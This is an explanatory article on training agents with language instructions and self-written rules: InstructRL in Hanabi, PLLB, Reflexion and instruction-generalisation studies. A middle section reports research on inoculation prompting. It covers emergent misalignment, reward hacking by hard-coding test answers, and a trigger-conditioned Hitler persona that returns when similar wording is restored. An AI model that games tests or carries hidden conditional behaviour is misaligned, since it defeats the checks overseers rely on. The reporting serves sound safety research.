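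The researchers also flipped some of the prior's answers at random. Scores with the original agents held up until about 10–15% of the answers were wrong, then fell. The method can tolerate these errors because a wrong answer in the prior changes only a small bonus, whereas a judge's wrong verdict changes the reward itself. When the prior approves a play that is likely to lose a life, the game's reward easily outweighs the 0.15-point bonus.

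### Ten people and three agents

Hu and Sadigh then asked ten people to play three games each, in random order. Each person played one game with the Q-learning agent, one with either the colour or the rank version of instructQ without seeing its instruction, and one with the other version after reading its instruction.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 |
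| InstructQ, instruction hidden | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 |
| InstructQ, instruction shown | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. Since a lost game scores 0, most of the difference comes from how often the team lost. Games that the team didn't lose averaged 19.6 points with Q-learning, 19.5 with the instruction hidden and 20.8 with it shown. Knowing the instruction mainly helped people avoid the three wrong plays that end a game, and did little to improve their scores in the other games.

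The gain came from people knowing the convention. Both instructQ conditions used the same two policies, and people who hadn't read the instruction did no better with them than with the baseline. Training on the instruction ensured that people could read a short, accurate description of the agent before the game. Those who read it agreed that the agent followed it (6.0 on a seven-point scale) and that it helped them (6.2). They also found the instructed agents easier to understand, more predictable and more trustworthy after reading it.

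Nobody received a description of the Q-learning agent, so the study can't separate the benefit of training on an instruction from the benefit of being told how a partner plays. Someone could have studied the baseline's games and written that it uses both colours and ranks to mark playable cards, usually the newest one. If people had scored 18 points with the baseline after reading this, InstructRL's training would have been unnecessary for this purpose. Hu and Sadigh argue that people coordinate better with a policy that can be summarized briefly, which implies that such a description would help less with the baseline. A fourth condition would have tested this and shown how much people gained from the sentence simply as sound advice about Hanabi.

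The sample is also small. The 10.9-point gap between the two instructQ conditions is large compared with its standard error, which is about 3.9 if the games are treated as independent. But if two more teams had lost in the last condition, its average would have dropped to about 14.5. The study provides reasonable evidence that knowing the instruction helps, but only a rough idea of how much.

### Adding the instruction after training

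Retraining an agent for every new partner takes a lot of compute, so Hu and Sadigh tried adding the instruction to an already trained agent. They kept the Q-learning agent's Q-values fixed and made it choose the action with the highest Q + λ log p. They then paired it with an instructQ agent trained on the same instruction.

This barely improved the scores. At the best value of λ, the score with the rank agent rose from 21.13 to 21.30, and the score with the colour agent from 21.86 to 22.04. Both gains are only slightly larger than their standard errors. By comparison, two instructQ agents with the same instruction score about 23.8 together. The improvement disappeared at larger values of λ, and the modified agent's self-play score fell steadily as λ rose. Someone facing a new partner would also have to play many games to find the right λ.

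Much of the difficulty arises because the Q-values are fixed after training. They estimate future points assuming that both players keep using the old convention. During InstructRL's training, by contrast, the Q-values change as the partner adapts to the favoured convention.

A made-up version of Say-Select, with exactly one ball worth +1, shows why a stronger pull from the prior doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Bob has learned a code in which "3" means ball 5. Picking ball 5 earns a point and picking ball 3 loses one, so the prior needs a pull of more than two points to make him match the numbers. But when Alice repeats "3" to end the game, quitting is only one point better than picking ball 3, so a pull that strong would make Bob keep picking up losing balls. No single value of λ can correct the first choice without spoiling the second. Training can, because it can change the Q-values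 for the first choice and leave those for the second alone.

InstructRL therefore trains a separate policy for each instruction. The colour policy has learned how to hint, how to interpret hints and when to take risks under one convention, and has not learned the other. A policy that can take any instruction, π(a | o, l), has to learn many conventions in the same network, and which instruction goes with each. It would need training games under many instructions, with partners who follow the same ones. In InstructRL, each new instruction requires training on another 250,000 batches of 128 games.

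### Language models as players

A language model can receive a new instruction at any time, so it might avoid this problem if it could play Hanabi well. Hu and Sadigh wrote in 2023 that even the largest language model could not play at a human level. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 later models in teams of two to five players. The best averaged about 15–18 points out of 25. Experienced people score about 18–23, and specialized agents score above 23 in self-play.

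Among the 2025 models tested, those that reason at length before answering scored much higher than the others, which mostly stayed below 10. These scores are not comparable with those in Hu and Sadigh's human study, because here a team that lost its last life kept the points it had already earned.

Ramesh and colleagues also compared a minimal prompt describing the visible situation with a fuller one that added deductions about each card, general Hanabi strategies and a step-by-step method for estimating probabilities. The fuller prompt raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini by 2.7 points on average, but lowered those of nearly all the models that didn't reason at length. Claude Sonnet 3.7's score fell by 4.1 points. Adding text after training can therefore change how a language model plays, but the model needs enough skill to make use of it. The experiment changed several parts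 of the prompt together, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the strategy advice.

Language models also coordinated more smoothly with unfamiliar partners than traditional reinforcement learning agents do. When a stronger model played with a weaker one, their score reliably fell between their self-play scores. If the models had relied on mismatched private codes, their score would typically have been lower than both.

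Designers can also learn what people expect from records of human play. Ramesh and colleagues list a dataset from AH2AC2, a 2025 challenge on coordination between people and AI, that contains 3,079 human games with up to three players. InstructRL trains on far more games than that, but a designer working on Hanabi no longer has to rely on an instruction alone.

### Removing an instruction after training

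Researchers working on language models have studied the reverse case, in which the instruction is present during training and absent afterwards. Removing the instruction can change a language model's behaviour, because the model receives it as input and can learn to behave differently without it. This doesn't happen with an InstructRL policy, which never receives the instruction.

Inoculation prompting is meant to keep a model from picking up bad habits from its training data. The training prompts explicitly request an undesired behaviour that the data contains, and later prompts omit the request. Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, both using supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation learning in which a model learns to reproduce recorded answers.

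Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions that were always answered in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish with the instruction and half were in French without it, and the model later answered in French.

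The same researchers applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, also gives harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this wider effect in three datasets, though the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, studied four other problems. One was reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in how success is checked. Every program in the training data passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. A model trained with a request for such programs later wrote more correct solutions and fewer hacks than one trained without the request. With two of the four wordings, it did better than before training. In another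 dataset, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings, which gave the model a shortcut for predicting them. Describing the shortcut in the training prompt made the model rely on it less later, and the best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### Why it might work

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In supervised fine-tuning, the push towards a recorded answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. If a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.1 without an instruction and 0.9 with one, the instruction reduces 1 − p from 0.9 to 0.1. Capitals are still surprising, so the model continues to learn to use them.

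Several results fit this explanation. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a prompt that resembled a working one but didn't mention the fault gave no protection. They also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The effect was weaker in a similar test with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals.

Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually protected the model better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. In a fifth test, none of the prompts drew out any reward hacking, so this measure could not predict which would work, but some of them still protected the model. The wording also mattered in ways that are hard to predict. One prompt told the model to behave as though a user's answer was right, and changing its first word from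 "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the effect simply to training under any fixed prompt and testing without it. Irrelevant prompts failed in the 2025 experiments, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

### When the instruction comes back

The main objection to inoculation is that it may hide a behaviour instead of preventing the model from learning it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that normally leads it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a particular answer format appears. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. When the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" was included in training, the behaviour almost disappeared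 in most runs tested with an empty system prompt. Putting the instruction back raised the rate to nearly 100%. In some runs, the behaviour also returned with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

This is partly expected, since the instruction is supposed to control an instruction-conditioned policy's behaviour. The responses to harmless and opposite sentences are more worrying because they suggest that the model had learned to react to loosely similar wording, a problem that a safety test with ordinary prompts would miss.

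Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made only two of the six models they tested more willing to follow requests for the bad behaviour. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which presents a testbed for reward hacking, reports that two Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt while the instruction was present and almost never after it was removed.

Africa and Holmes tried to make the instruction impossible to restore. They replaced the English sentence with a newly trained token, a vector that no typed text can produce, and deleted the token after fine-tuning. With an English inoculation prompt, typing it back in produced misaligned answers 12–32% of the time in the informative tests, compared with at most 8% when typing the English description after the token was deleted. The method failed against sycophancy and harassment, and they conclude that it blocks access to the behaviour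 without removing it. In some tests, an attacker with access to the model's weights could still restore part of the behaviour.

### What changes with reinforcement learning

All the quantitative inoculation results from Tan, Wichers, Dubiński, Africa and their colleagues come from supervised fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues moved closer to reinforcement learning by training models on their own answers. When the inoculation prompt was restored, GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced these misaligned answers.

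In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so a prompt that requests reward hacking makes it try more hacks, and every hack that succeeds earns reward. The same request in supervised fine-tuning leaves the recorded answers unchanged. One such prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tells the model that it is in reinforcement learning, asks it to hack whenever it can, and describes this as helpful because it exposes weak tests. The prompt may make hacking seem harmless, but it can also give the model more practice at it.

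The available results fit both effects. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning and reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%. Those evaluations left out the training prompt, so they don't show what happens when it is put back. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) measures reward hacking directly, after reinforcement learning on coding tasks with a prompt that encouraged hacking. It reports hacking rates from 23% to 45% under four different test prompts, with wide margins of error, and describes the suppression as partial and inconsistent. Inoculation may therefore do more to stop reward hacking from spreading into general misbehaviour than to stop the hacking itself.

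A variant called recontextualization separates the two effects by changing the prompt between generation and training. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the model first produces answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them as if the prompt had permitted it. The model gets less practice at hacking and learns to behave well even when the instruction permits misbehaviour.

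## Agents that write their own rules

InstructRL needs someone who already knows which convention the agent should learn, and its instruction stays the same throughout training. Srivastava and colleagues developed Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck (PLLB), in which the agent's own system writes a rule from experience, rather than receiving an instruction, and rewrites the rule as training continues.

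### From episodes to a rule

PLLB repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays some episodes with its current policy and records the rewards.
2. A language model receives the episodes with the highest rewards and those with the lowest, labelled as such, and writes a rule for earning high reward.
3. The agent trains further with the rule as a guide.

The language model can't write a rule until some episodes have gone clearly better than others. It needs the failures because successes alone can be misleading. If every episode in the ball room begins with a step forward, a model given only the successful ones might attribute their success to that step.

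Agents that learn by Q-learning use InstructRL's update, with the rule in place of the instruction. If the agent is a language model, PLLB adds the rule to its prompt. The rule is only a partial bottleneck for Q-learning agents, because they also update their Q-values directly from the episodes and can keep knowledge that no rule contains.

### Say-Select without an instruction

Srivastava and colleagues first tried PLLB on a version of Say-Select in which two of the five balls are worth +1. Both players learned by Q-learning. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open language model, wrote the listener's first rule after 200 episodes and new rules every 500 episodes.

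The researchers scored the interpretability of the listener's policy from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the number-matching policy that people prefer. This measure is narrower than the everyday meaning of "interpretable", because a scrambled code gets a low score even if someone could explain it in a sentence.

In one example, the first rule was to choose ball 4 whenever the speaker said 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second rule matched four of the five numbers, and by the fifth rule the listener was to choose the ball with the number the speaker said. The table compares full PLLB with a version that used only high-reward episodes and a version whose rules were corrupted by labelling good episodes as bad. Each figure is an average over five trials.

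| Source of the rules | Reward after 500, 1,000 and 6,000 episodes | Similarity to number-matching |
|---|---|---|
| High- and low-reward episodes | 0.63, 0.80, 0.96 | 0.77, 0.87, 0.97 |
| High-reward episodes only | 0.53, 0.70, 0.91 | 0.75, 0.80, 0.88 |
| Corrupted labels | 0.21, 0.45, 0.80 | 0.55, 0.57, 0.65 |

PLLB thus learned the convention that InstructRL learns from a human instruction, and about as fast. The cycle probably amplifies small biases. A rule that partly matches the numbers makes the listener match them more often. The speaker then earns more reward by naming the ball it wants picked, and the next batch of successful episodes contains more matching for the language model to describe.

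The corrupted rules complicate this result. They slowed learning, but the listener still ended up closer to number-matching than an ordinary Q-learner with no rule. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that even corrupted language may bias an agent towards human-like behaviour. Hu and Sadigh cite related work by Kumar and colleagues, who found that agents behaved more like people when they also learned to predict representations of human-written task descriptions. Those descriptions were not deliberately corrupted, so the finding doesn't explain this case.

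A simpler explanation is the wording of the prompt. As in InstructRL, the prompt ends with the speaker's number and the words "So I should select", which a language model may well complete by repeating the number, especially if the rule is confusing. If so, part of the push towards the human convention came from the researchers' wording rather than anything the agent discovered. A run with the same prompt and no rule would have measured this, but the paper doesn't report one. Rewording the prompt that asks for the rule made little difference, but those tests left the "So I should select" prompt unchanged.

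A second test gives better evidence that the content of the rule matters. When the speaker used a fixed, scrambled code, PLLB's listener adapted faster than InstructRL's, whose instruction was wrong for that code. One of PLLB's final rules listed all five pairs, such as ball 4 for "2" and ball 5 for "3", so the language model could describe a counter-intuitive code when the rewards supported it. Ordinary Q-learning also handles a scrambled code well. PLLB's advantage in this game is that it can both settle on the human convention with a partner that is still learning and adapt to a strange code with a partner that is fixed.

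### A maze with coloured cells

In Say-Select, one sentence can describe almost the whole policy. Mazes are harder because most of each route is specific to one maze. Srivastava and colleagues generated random mazes of 7 by 7 cells, with a reward of 1 divided by the number of steps taken to reach the goal. Cells where the best move was south could be red, and cells where it was north and then east could be blue, but about half of these cells were left blank.

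The agent wrote its first rule after solving the maze twice and a new one every five episodes. The researchers switched the regularisation weight λ between 0 and 1 from step to step. Solving a maze in 12 steps earns 1/12, about 0.08. At λ = 1, the prior therefore outweighs the Q-values even if it makes one direction only 10% more likely than another (log 1.1 ≈ 0.095). In effect, the move depends on the rule at some steps and on the Q-values at others.

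PLLB learned the first maze no faster than ordinary tabular Q-learning. In a new maze with the same colour code but a different route, it learned faster than the tabular agent, whose Q-values applied only to the old cells. A third agent, which estimated Q-values with a linear formula that included the cell's colour, started well in the new maze but took longer to finish learning it. When the code changed so that red meant west and blue meant east and then south, PLLB adapted quickly, but the linear agent did not recover.

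Under the first colour code, every trial ended with a rule that included the red pattern, and 60% ended with one that included the full blue pattern. After the change, every trial still ended with the red pattern, and 50% ended with the full blue pattern. The blue pattern is harder because the right move depends on the previous move as well as the colour.

With the final rules but without Q-values, the language model solved 0% of the mazes in the time allowed. The rules cover only the coloured cells, so the agent needs the Q-values for the rest of the route. This is the clearest case of rules improving a policy that they can't fully describe.

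The tabular agent is a weak baseline because it had no information about colour. The linear agent did, but a linear formula is a poor way to use it. A fairer baseline would count which move followed each colour in successful episodes and use those counts as the prior. It would probably find the red pattern without using language.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether the rules help people. They asked 50 university students to solve a maze on a screen that showed only the cells they had visited and the walls they had hit. One group had no help. Another had a picture of a different maze with the same colour code and an arrow showing the best move in every cell. The third had a rule generated by PLLB. Students with the rule needed fewer steps than either other group, and they rated the rule as more useful than the picture.

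The picture was hard to use because most of its arrows were irrelevant to the new maze. The study shows that people benefit when the reusable part of a policy is separated from the rest, but not that a sentence does this better than, say, a small key with a red square and an arrow pointing down.

### Rules for describing images

PLLB can also improve agents that communicate in full sentences. In two other tasks, a speaker describes a hidden image and a listener tries to reproduce it. The speaker is a pretrained model with the rule in its prompt, so it works like an instruction-conditioned policy whose instruction is written by the system it belongs to.

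The Builder task uses simple pictures of coloured shapes. Before there were any rules, the speaker's descriptions were hard to use. One grouped several dots into "sets of matching locations" and mixed two ways of writing coordinates. The language model then compared the five descriptions that led to the best reconstructions with the five that led to the worst, and wrote rules requiring exact positions in a consistent format. Here too the agents chose among equally good conventions, with different trials settling on different formats, such as (x, y) or "x=0.XX".

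Listeners did better with PLLB's descriptions than with the original ones, whether they started from scratch in each round or kept learning across rounds. With corrupted rules, continued training helped little. Twenty people then rebuilt ten pictures each, five from each kind of description. They were faster and more accurate with PLLB's descriptions, and 55% preferred them. About a third preferred the originals, which gave them more freedom.

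The Birds task uses 50 photographs of ten species, and the listener is the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers rewarded one property at a time: the bird's colour, the background or the species. For each photograph, they chose three others that differed in that property but were otherwise similar. CLIP, a network that turns images into vectors, then measured distances for the reward:

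r = Σ [d(generated, contrast image) − d(generated, target)]

where d is the distance between two vectors and the sum runs over the three contrast images. The reward is high when the generated picture is closer to the target than to the alternatives.

| Source of the rules | Colour | Background | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 1.69 | 1.27 | 1.59 |
| High- and low-reward descriptions | 2.93 | 2.30 | 2.69 |
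| High-reward descriptions only | 2.64 | 1.78 | 2.51 |
| Corrupted labels | 1.43 | 1.01 | 1.21 |

The margins of error are 0.3 to 0.5, so the gain over no rules is clear, but the benefit of including bad examples is clear only for the background. Without bad examples, the rules often included irrelevant features. One rule was to describe the bird's actions, and the speaker then produced captions about mating displays.

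The rules also transferred to human speakers. Twelve people described the photographs, six of them using PLLB's rules. A person without a rule wrote that barbed wire was an uncomfortable stop for a bird, while a person with the colour rule listed the colours of the bird's chest, head, wings and beak. The rules led to significantly better pictures for colour and species, but not for background. With six people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

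### Grasping a heavy bag

The last task was to lift a paper bag off a shelf with a robot arm. A separate network, already trained on 50 recorded movements, planned the arm's path. PLLB only had to learn where to grip, by choosing a point in the camera image. A successful lift received a reward of 0, missing the bag received −100, and other failures received a penalty based on the strain on the arm's shoulder joint.

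A heavy bag can tear if a robot grips it by the handles, but the vision-language model Molmo suggested gripping there when asked without any examples. After one successful grasp, PLLB gave Molmo an image of a good grip and an image of a bad one, and asked for a rule. Molmo's rules then shifted towards gripping the middle or bottom of the bag.

Averaged over 20 random seeds, PLLB earned more reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, corrupted rules or a fixed rule based on Molmo's first suggestion. With a new bag in a new place, it also did better than ordinary learning and the fixed rule. Like InstructRL's instruction in the scrambled version of Say-Select, the fixed rule sounded sensible, but reward showed it to be wrong. Srivastava and colleagues call the agent that follows this rule the "Oracle", which is a confusing name because the rule is bad advice.

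The result depended on a particular vision-language model. Most others were poor at recognising marked points. One produced the rule that the robot should grip a visible, unobstructed point, but that rule fits bad grips as well as good ones.

### Rule, instruction or description?

All these systems pair a learning agent with a sentence, as InstructRL does, but they differ in who supplies the sentence, whether experience can revise it, and whether it changes what the agent learns or only describes the result.

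| Case | Who supplies it? | Can experience revise it? | What does it affect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructRL's instruction | A person | No | What the policy learns |
| PLLB's rule | The agent's own system | Yes | What the agent learns or does next |
| Reflexion's notes | The agent's own system | Yes | The next attempt, with fixed weights |
| Description written after training | Whoever studies the agent | Only if someone rewrites it | Nothing in the agent |
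| Invented code | The agents, as moves in the game | Yes, through reward | The partner's actions |
| Advice from another agent | The other agent | Depends on the receiver | The receiver's behaviour |

Deleting PLLB's rule in the middle of training would change what the agent learns next. A description written after training, such as a summary of how the ordinary Q-learning agent uses hints in Hanabi, may be accurate and useful, but deleting it would not change the agent.

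A code that agents invent is a convention, whereas a rule is a statement that describes or recommends a convention. When two Q-learners settle on the message "3" for ball 5, the message has a meaning that reward has shaped, but neither agent has a sentence about how to play.

### Notes from failed attempts

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known system for testing what counts as learning. A language model attempts a task, an evaluator assesses the attempt, and the model writes a short note about what went wrong. The prompt for the next attempt includes this note. The system keeps between one and three notes and never changes the model's weights.

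In one household task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found the mug first, looked for the lamp in the wrong place and failed. It then wrote a note to go to desk 1, find the lamp and then look for the mug. The second attempt succeeded.

Such a note is a rule by the definition used here, because it comes from the agent's system, experience can revise it, and it changes later behaviour. Whether this counts as reinforcement learning depends partly on how "policy" is defined. If the policy is the fixed model alone, the agent has learned nothing, but Shinn and colleagues define the policy as the model together with its memory, so each note updates the policy.

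The agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks over repeated attempts, while the same agent without notes stopped improving after six or seven tries. However, each note was about a task that the agent then retried in the same room, so part of the gain came from remembering where things were, which wouldn't help in another house. PLLB's maze rules passed a stricter test, which used a maze with a different route.

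On questions that required combining several Wikipedia articles, an agent with notes did 8 percentage points better than one that kept only the record of its last attempt. Both agents learned after each attempt whether their answer was correct, which an assistant helping a user would not usually know.

For programming tasks, the model had to write its own tests. Shinn and colleagues removed parts of the system on 50 hard problems in the language Rust:

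| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no notes | 60% |
| Notes without tests | 52% |
| Tests without notes | 60% |
| Tests and notes | 68% |

A difference of 8 points here is only four problems, but the pattern makes sense because, without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its program was already right and sometimes broke working code. Bad tests also hurt performance. On one set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77.1% against GPT-4's 80.1%. On another set, where the figure was only 1.4%, Reflexion raised the score from 80.1% to 91.0%. A self-written rule can be no more reliable than the judgement of success it is based on, and a policy trained on a faulty reward has a similar problem.

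Reflexion also gave no benefit with a weak model, which solved 26% of problems with or without it. On a shopping website, the researchers stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving and its notes were unhelpful. The agent needed to try very different searches, but it didn't find them by reflecting on similar failures.

Work from 2026 has moved towards larger collections of rules. *NLPG* (2026) describes a system that gathers lessons from many attempts, scores them, and stores the reusable ones by task category and by the part of the program that needs them. The models remain fixed. *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) instead updates both the model's weights and its rules from the same attempts, and scores each rule by how useful it is likely to be. That design is closer to PLLB, because the policy can also learn things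 that the rules leave out.

*From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (2026) found that fixed language models improved when they received useful rules written by people, but rules learned from the models' own attempts gave no reliable overall gain. More feedback and a wider search helped some intermediate steps without changing that outcome. The result suggests that such agents can be better at using good rules than at finding them, although the human-written rules also came with information about which tasks they suited. The experiments covered two 7-billion-parameter models and three text benchmarks, and did not include a matched test of Reflexion.

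### Advice passed to another agent

The same sentence can be a rule for one agent and an instruction for another, depending on its relation to each. The maze sentence was a rule for the PLLB agent that wrote it, but it became an instruction for the students who read it, because it came from outside and guided what they did.

*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of handover in ten simple video games. Players had to discover the rules of each game, such as which coloured squares were deadly, and then write advice for the next player. The study split 120 people into three equal groups. One group learned from experience alone, one also received advice from a person, and one also received advice from a computer model. The model also played under all three conditions.

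It treats advice as evidence, not as a command. For each possible theory T of how the game works, it computes

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) · P(L | T) · P(T)

where E is the player's own experience and L is the advice. P(L | T) is the probability that someone who believed T would write that advice, which a language model estimates. P(T) favours simpler theories.

Suppose a player thinks yellow squares are equally likely to be deadly or harmless, and then reads "avoid yellow". If someone who believes yellow is deadly is 20 times as likely to give that advice as someone who believes it is harmless, the probability that yellow is deadly rises to 95%. The player then touches a yellow square by accident and survives. If the chance of surviving is 1% when yellow is deadly and 100% when it is harmless, the probability that yellow is deadly drops to about 17%, so this one experience outweighs the advice.

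Colas and colleagues report that advice reduced risky moves and sped up important discoveries for both people and models, and that knowledge passed successfully between the two groups. To study how knowledge builds up, they also ran chains of ten agents in which each agent had two lives before writing to the next.

The researchers didn't test instruction-conditioned reinforcement learning, because such agents usually need thousands of episodes paired with sentences to learn what the words mean, and a player receives only one new message per game. Their model avoids this problem by starting with a pretrained language model and a formal language for describing games. InstructRL also uses a pretrained language model, but it never treats its instruction as less credible, however often rewards contradict it.

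### Does the rule have to be in words?

PLLB's results may come from summarising successful behaviour rather than from language in particular. The idea that language suits such summaries is older. In *Learning with Latent Language*, Andreas, Klein and Levine trained a model to interpret descriptions, then learned new tasks by searching for the description that worked best. They argue that sentences capture the natural structure of tasks because people's words already mark useful distinctions.

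Srivastava and colleagues give three replies to the objection. A learned code without words would need training on many related tasks before it meant anything, while a language model can summarise a single task straight away. Corrupted rules worked much worse than accurate ones, so the benefit can't come just from adding a summary step. People can also read the rules, unlike a learned code.

The first reply is a good practical reason to use language. The second shows that the content of the summary matters, but not that it has to be in words. Pang and colleagues' TALAR is some evidence that it doesn't, since its agent did about as well with a plain binary string as with a code in logical form, although the system needed a large dataset. The third reply is strong for the human studies but irrelevant to how fast the agent itself learns. A direct test would give the same agent the same discovered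 pattern, once as a sentence and once as a table of colours and moves.

A readable rule can still be uninformative. One Birds rule called for language that conveys the mood, such as "the serenity of a snowy day". An early maze rule ranked north, east and south above west, which gives little guidance on where to turn. Smaller language models tended to add empty advice, such as always taking the action with the highest reward. Rules can also reflect luck, because when rewards are partly random, the highest-reward episodes may not show the best strategy. Srivastava and colleagues suggest leaving out these outlier episodes.

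They regard misplaced trust as the more serious danger, since someone might rely on a fluent but wrong rule where safety is at stake. They propose better models and human checks of the rules. They also argue that if the reward itself is faulty, a readable rule makes the fault easier to notice than a network's weights would. This is plausible when the rule describes the fault, but it may not, because a language model writes the rule from a sample of episodes without access to the Q-values. In the maze, the rules left out most of what the agent needed to know. They could omit a harmful habit in the same way, so people need to check the agent's behaviour as well as its rules.

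## Following instructions never seen in training

An agent that could obey only the sentences in its training data would be of little use to someone typing requests. Researchers therefore hold some instructions out of training and test agents on them. An instruction can be new in several ways, and agents often handle one kind of novelty but fail at another.

### Five kinds of novelty

Suppose an agent in a larger version of the ball room has trained on short commands such as "go to the red ball" and "go to the blue box".

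| What is new | Example | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | "Head over to the red ball" | The agent connects a new phrasing with a task it has practised |
| The combination of known words | "Go to the blue ball", after training only on red balls and blue boxes | It has learned colour and shape as separate parts |
| The words themselves | "Go to the crimson ball" | It has some source of meaning besides its own rewards |
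| The length | "Go to the red ball, then the blue box, then the green key" | It can keep its place in a sequence |
| The rules of the world | "Balls are poisonous, and whoever holds the key can open the box" | It can work out what to do from a description |

Real tests often combine several kinds of novelty. A paraphrase, for example, usually contains new words as well as a new sentence pattern. If a network learns its vocabulary from scratch, the embedding of an unknown word is random, so the word can't guide the agent. The agent then needs a pretrained text encoder or a definition elsewhere in the text, though it might also succeed by elimination. An agent told to "go to the zorp" in a room with a ball and one unfamiliar object can rule out the ball and go to the other object.

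Longer instructions raise a different problem because they usually require more actions. If an agent completes any single command 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete five in a row only 59% of the time, even if it interprets every word correctly. A fair test of length would compare the agent's success on a long instruction with its success when it receives the same steps one at a time. Luketina and colleagues found in 2019 that agents generally had to learn each single command before they could train on sequences of them.

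### New combinations, and what the training world contributes

People who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John", but critics have long doubted that neural networks generalise this systematically. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) tested how much such generalisation depends on the training environment. The agent had a simple design that concatenated image and sentence features, and it learned from reward in a simulated 3D room.

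In one task, the agent learned to find every object in a set but lift only some of them. When told to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time. In a harder task, it learned to lift every object but put only some on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining objects in the right place more than 90% of the time, although each attempt took around 50 actions. Hill and colleagues point out that lifting works the same way for every object in this simulator, so the agent didn't need to adapt the movement for each one.

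Negation was harder. The room held two objects, and "find not a box" told the agent to look at the one that wasn't a box. The agent trained on positive instructions for all the objects but on negative instructions for only some, and the test used negative instructions for the rest.

| Objects used in negative training instructions | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on held-out negations |
|---|---|---|
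| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the agent that trained on six objects usually did the opposite of the instruction. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a list of the other training objects. Such lists would not help with a new object, but the meaning of "find" and the object's name would still lead the agent to it. With 100 objects, learning what "not" does was apparently easier than learning 100 lists.

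The agent's viewpoint also mattered. The researchers built a 2D grid version of the putting task to match the 3D room. Each had ten objects, and the agent practised putting only three of them.

| World | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, whole area visible from above | 99% | 40% |
| Grid, small window centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| 3D room, first-person view | 99% | 63% |

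Centring the view on the agent accounted for most of the gap between the grid and the 3D room, probably because an object just ahead then looks the same wherever the agent stands. Hiding part of the grid without centring the view did not bring the same gain. These figures are rough, because each condition had only five agents and the grid agents varied widely. The 3D result is well below the 90% in the original putting task, which had more objects, so the viewpoint did not make up for a lack of variety.

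In another comparison, a network that learned from single still images chose the right object for 80% of new colour-shape pairs, while an agent that could move around chose correctly every time. Movement gave the agent many views of each object without any extra labels.

Hill and colleagues also tested an agent without language instructions. In a grid with two types of object, it had to collect one object to discover which type earned reward, and then collect the rest of that type. On new colour-shape combinations, its performance fell about as much as that of an agent given the name of the right type. They treat this result as suggestive, but some success on new combinations may come from how an agent sees objects rather than how it processes sentences.

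When these agents were built, researchers usually trained the vocabulary from scratch. Pretrained text encoders have since changed what counts as a new word, but the lesson about variety has held up better. GLAM, a language-model agent from 2023, handled new nouns but not new names for its six actions, which had never varied in training. Work from 2025 also shows that new combinations are still harder than new wording, even with a pretrained encoder.

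### From templates to typed requests

Agents that learn from reward typically train on instructions generated from templates. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) asked whether an agent trained this way could follow sentences typed by people. They encoded the instructions with the pretrained language model BERT and kept its weights fixed, so that a synonym new to the agent could have an encoding close to that of a word it had seen in training.

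In the main task, the agent trained on sentences such as "Put a mug on the tray", with ten movable objects and two places to put them. Each room held three of the objects and both places, so a random choice would succeed one time in six. The researchers then replaced the nouns with synonyms. They also showed people a red object and a white bed or tray, and asked them to request in their own words that the object be put there, without mentioning the colours. These requests, such as "Keep the cup in atub", used 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates.

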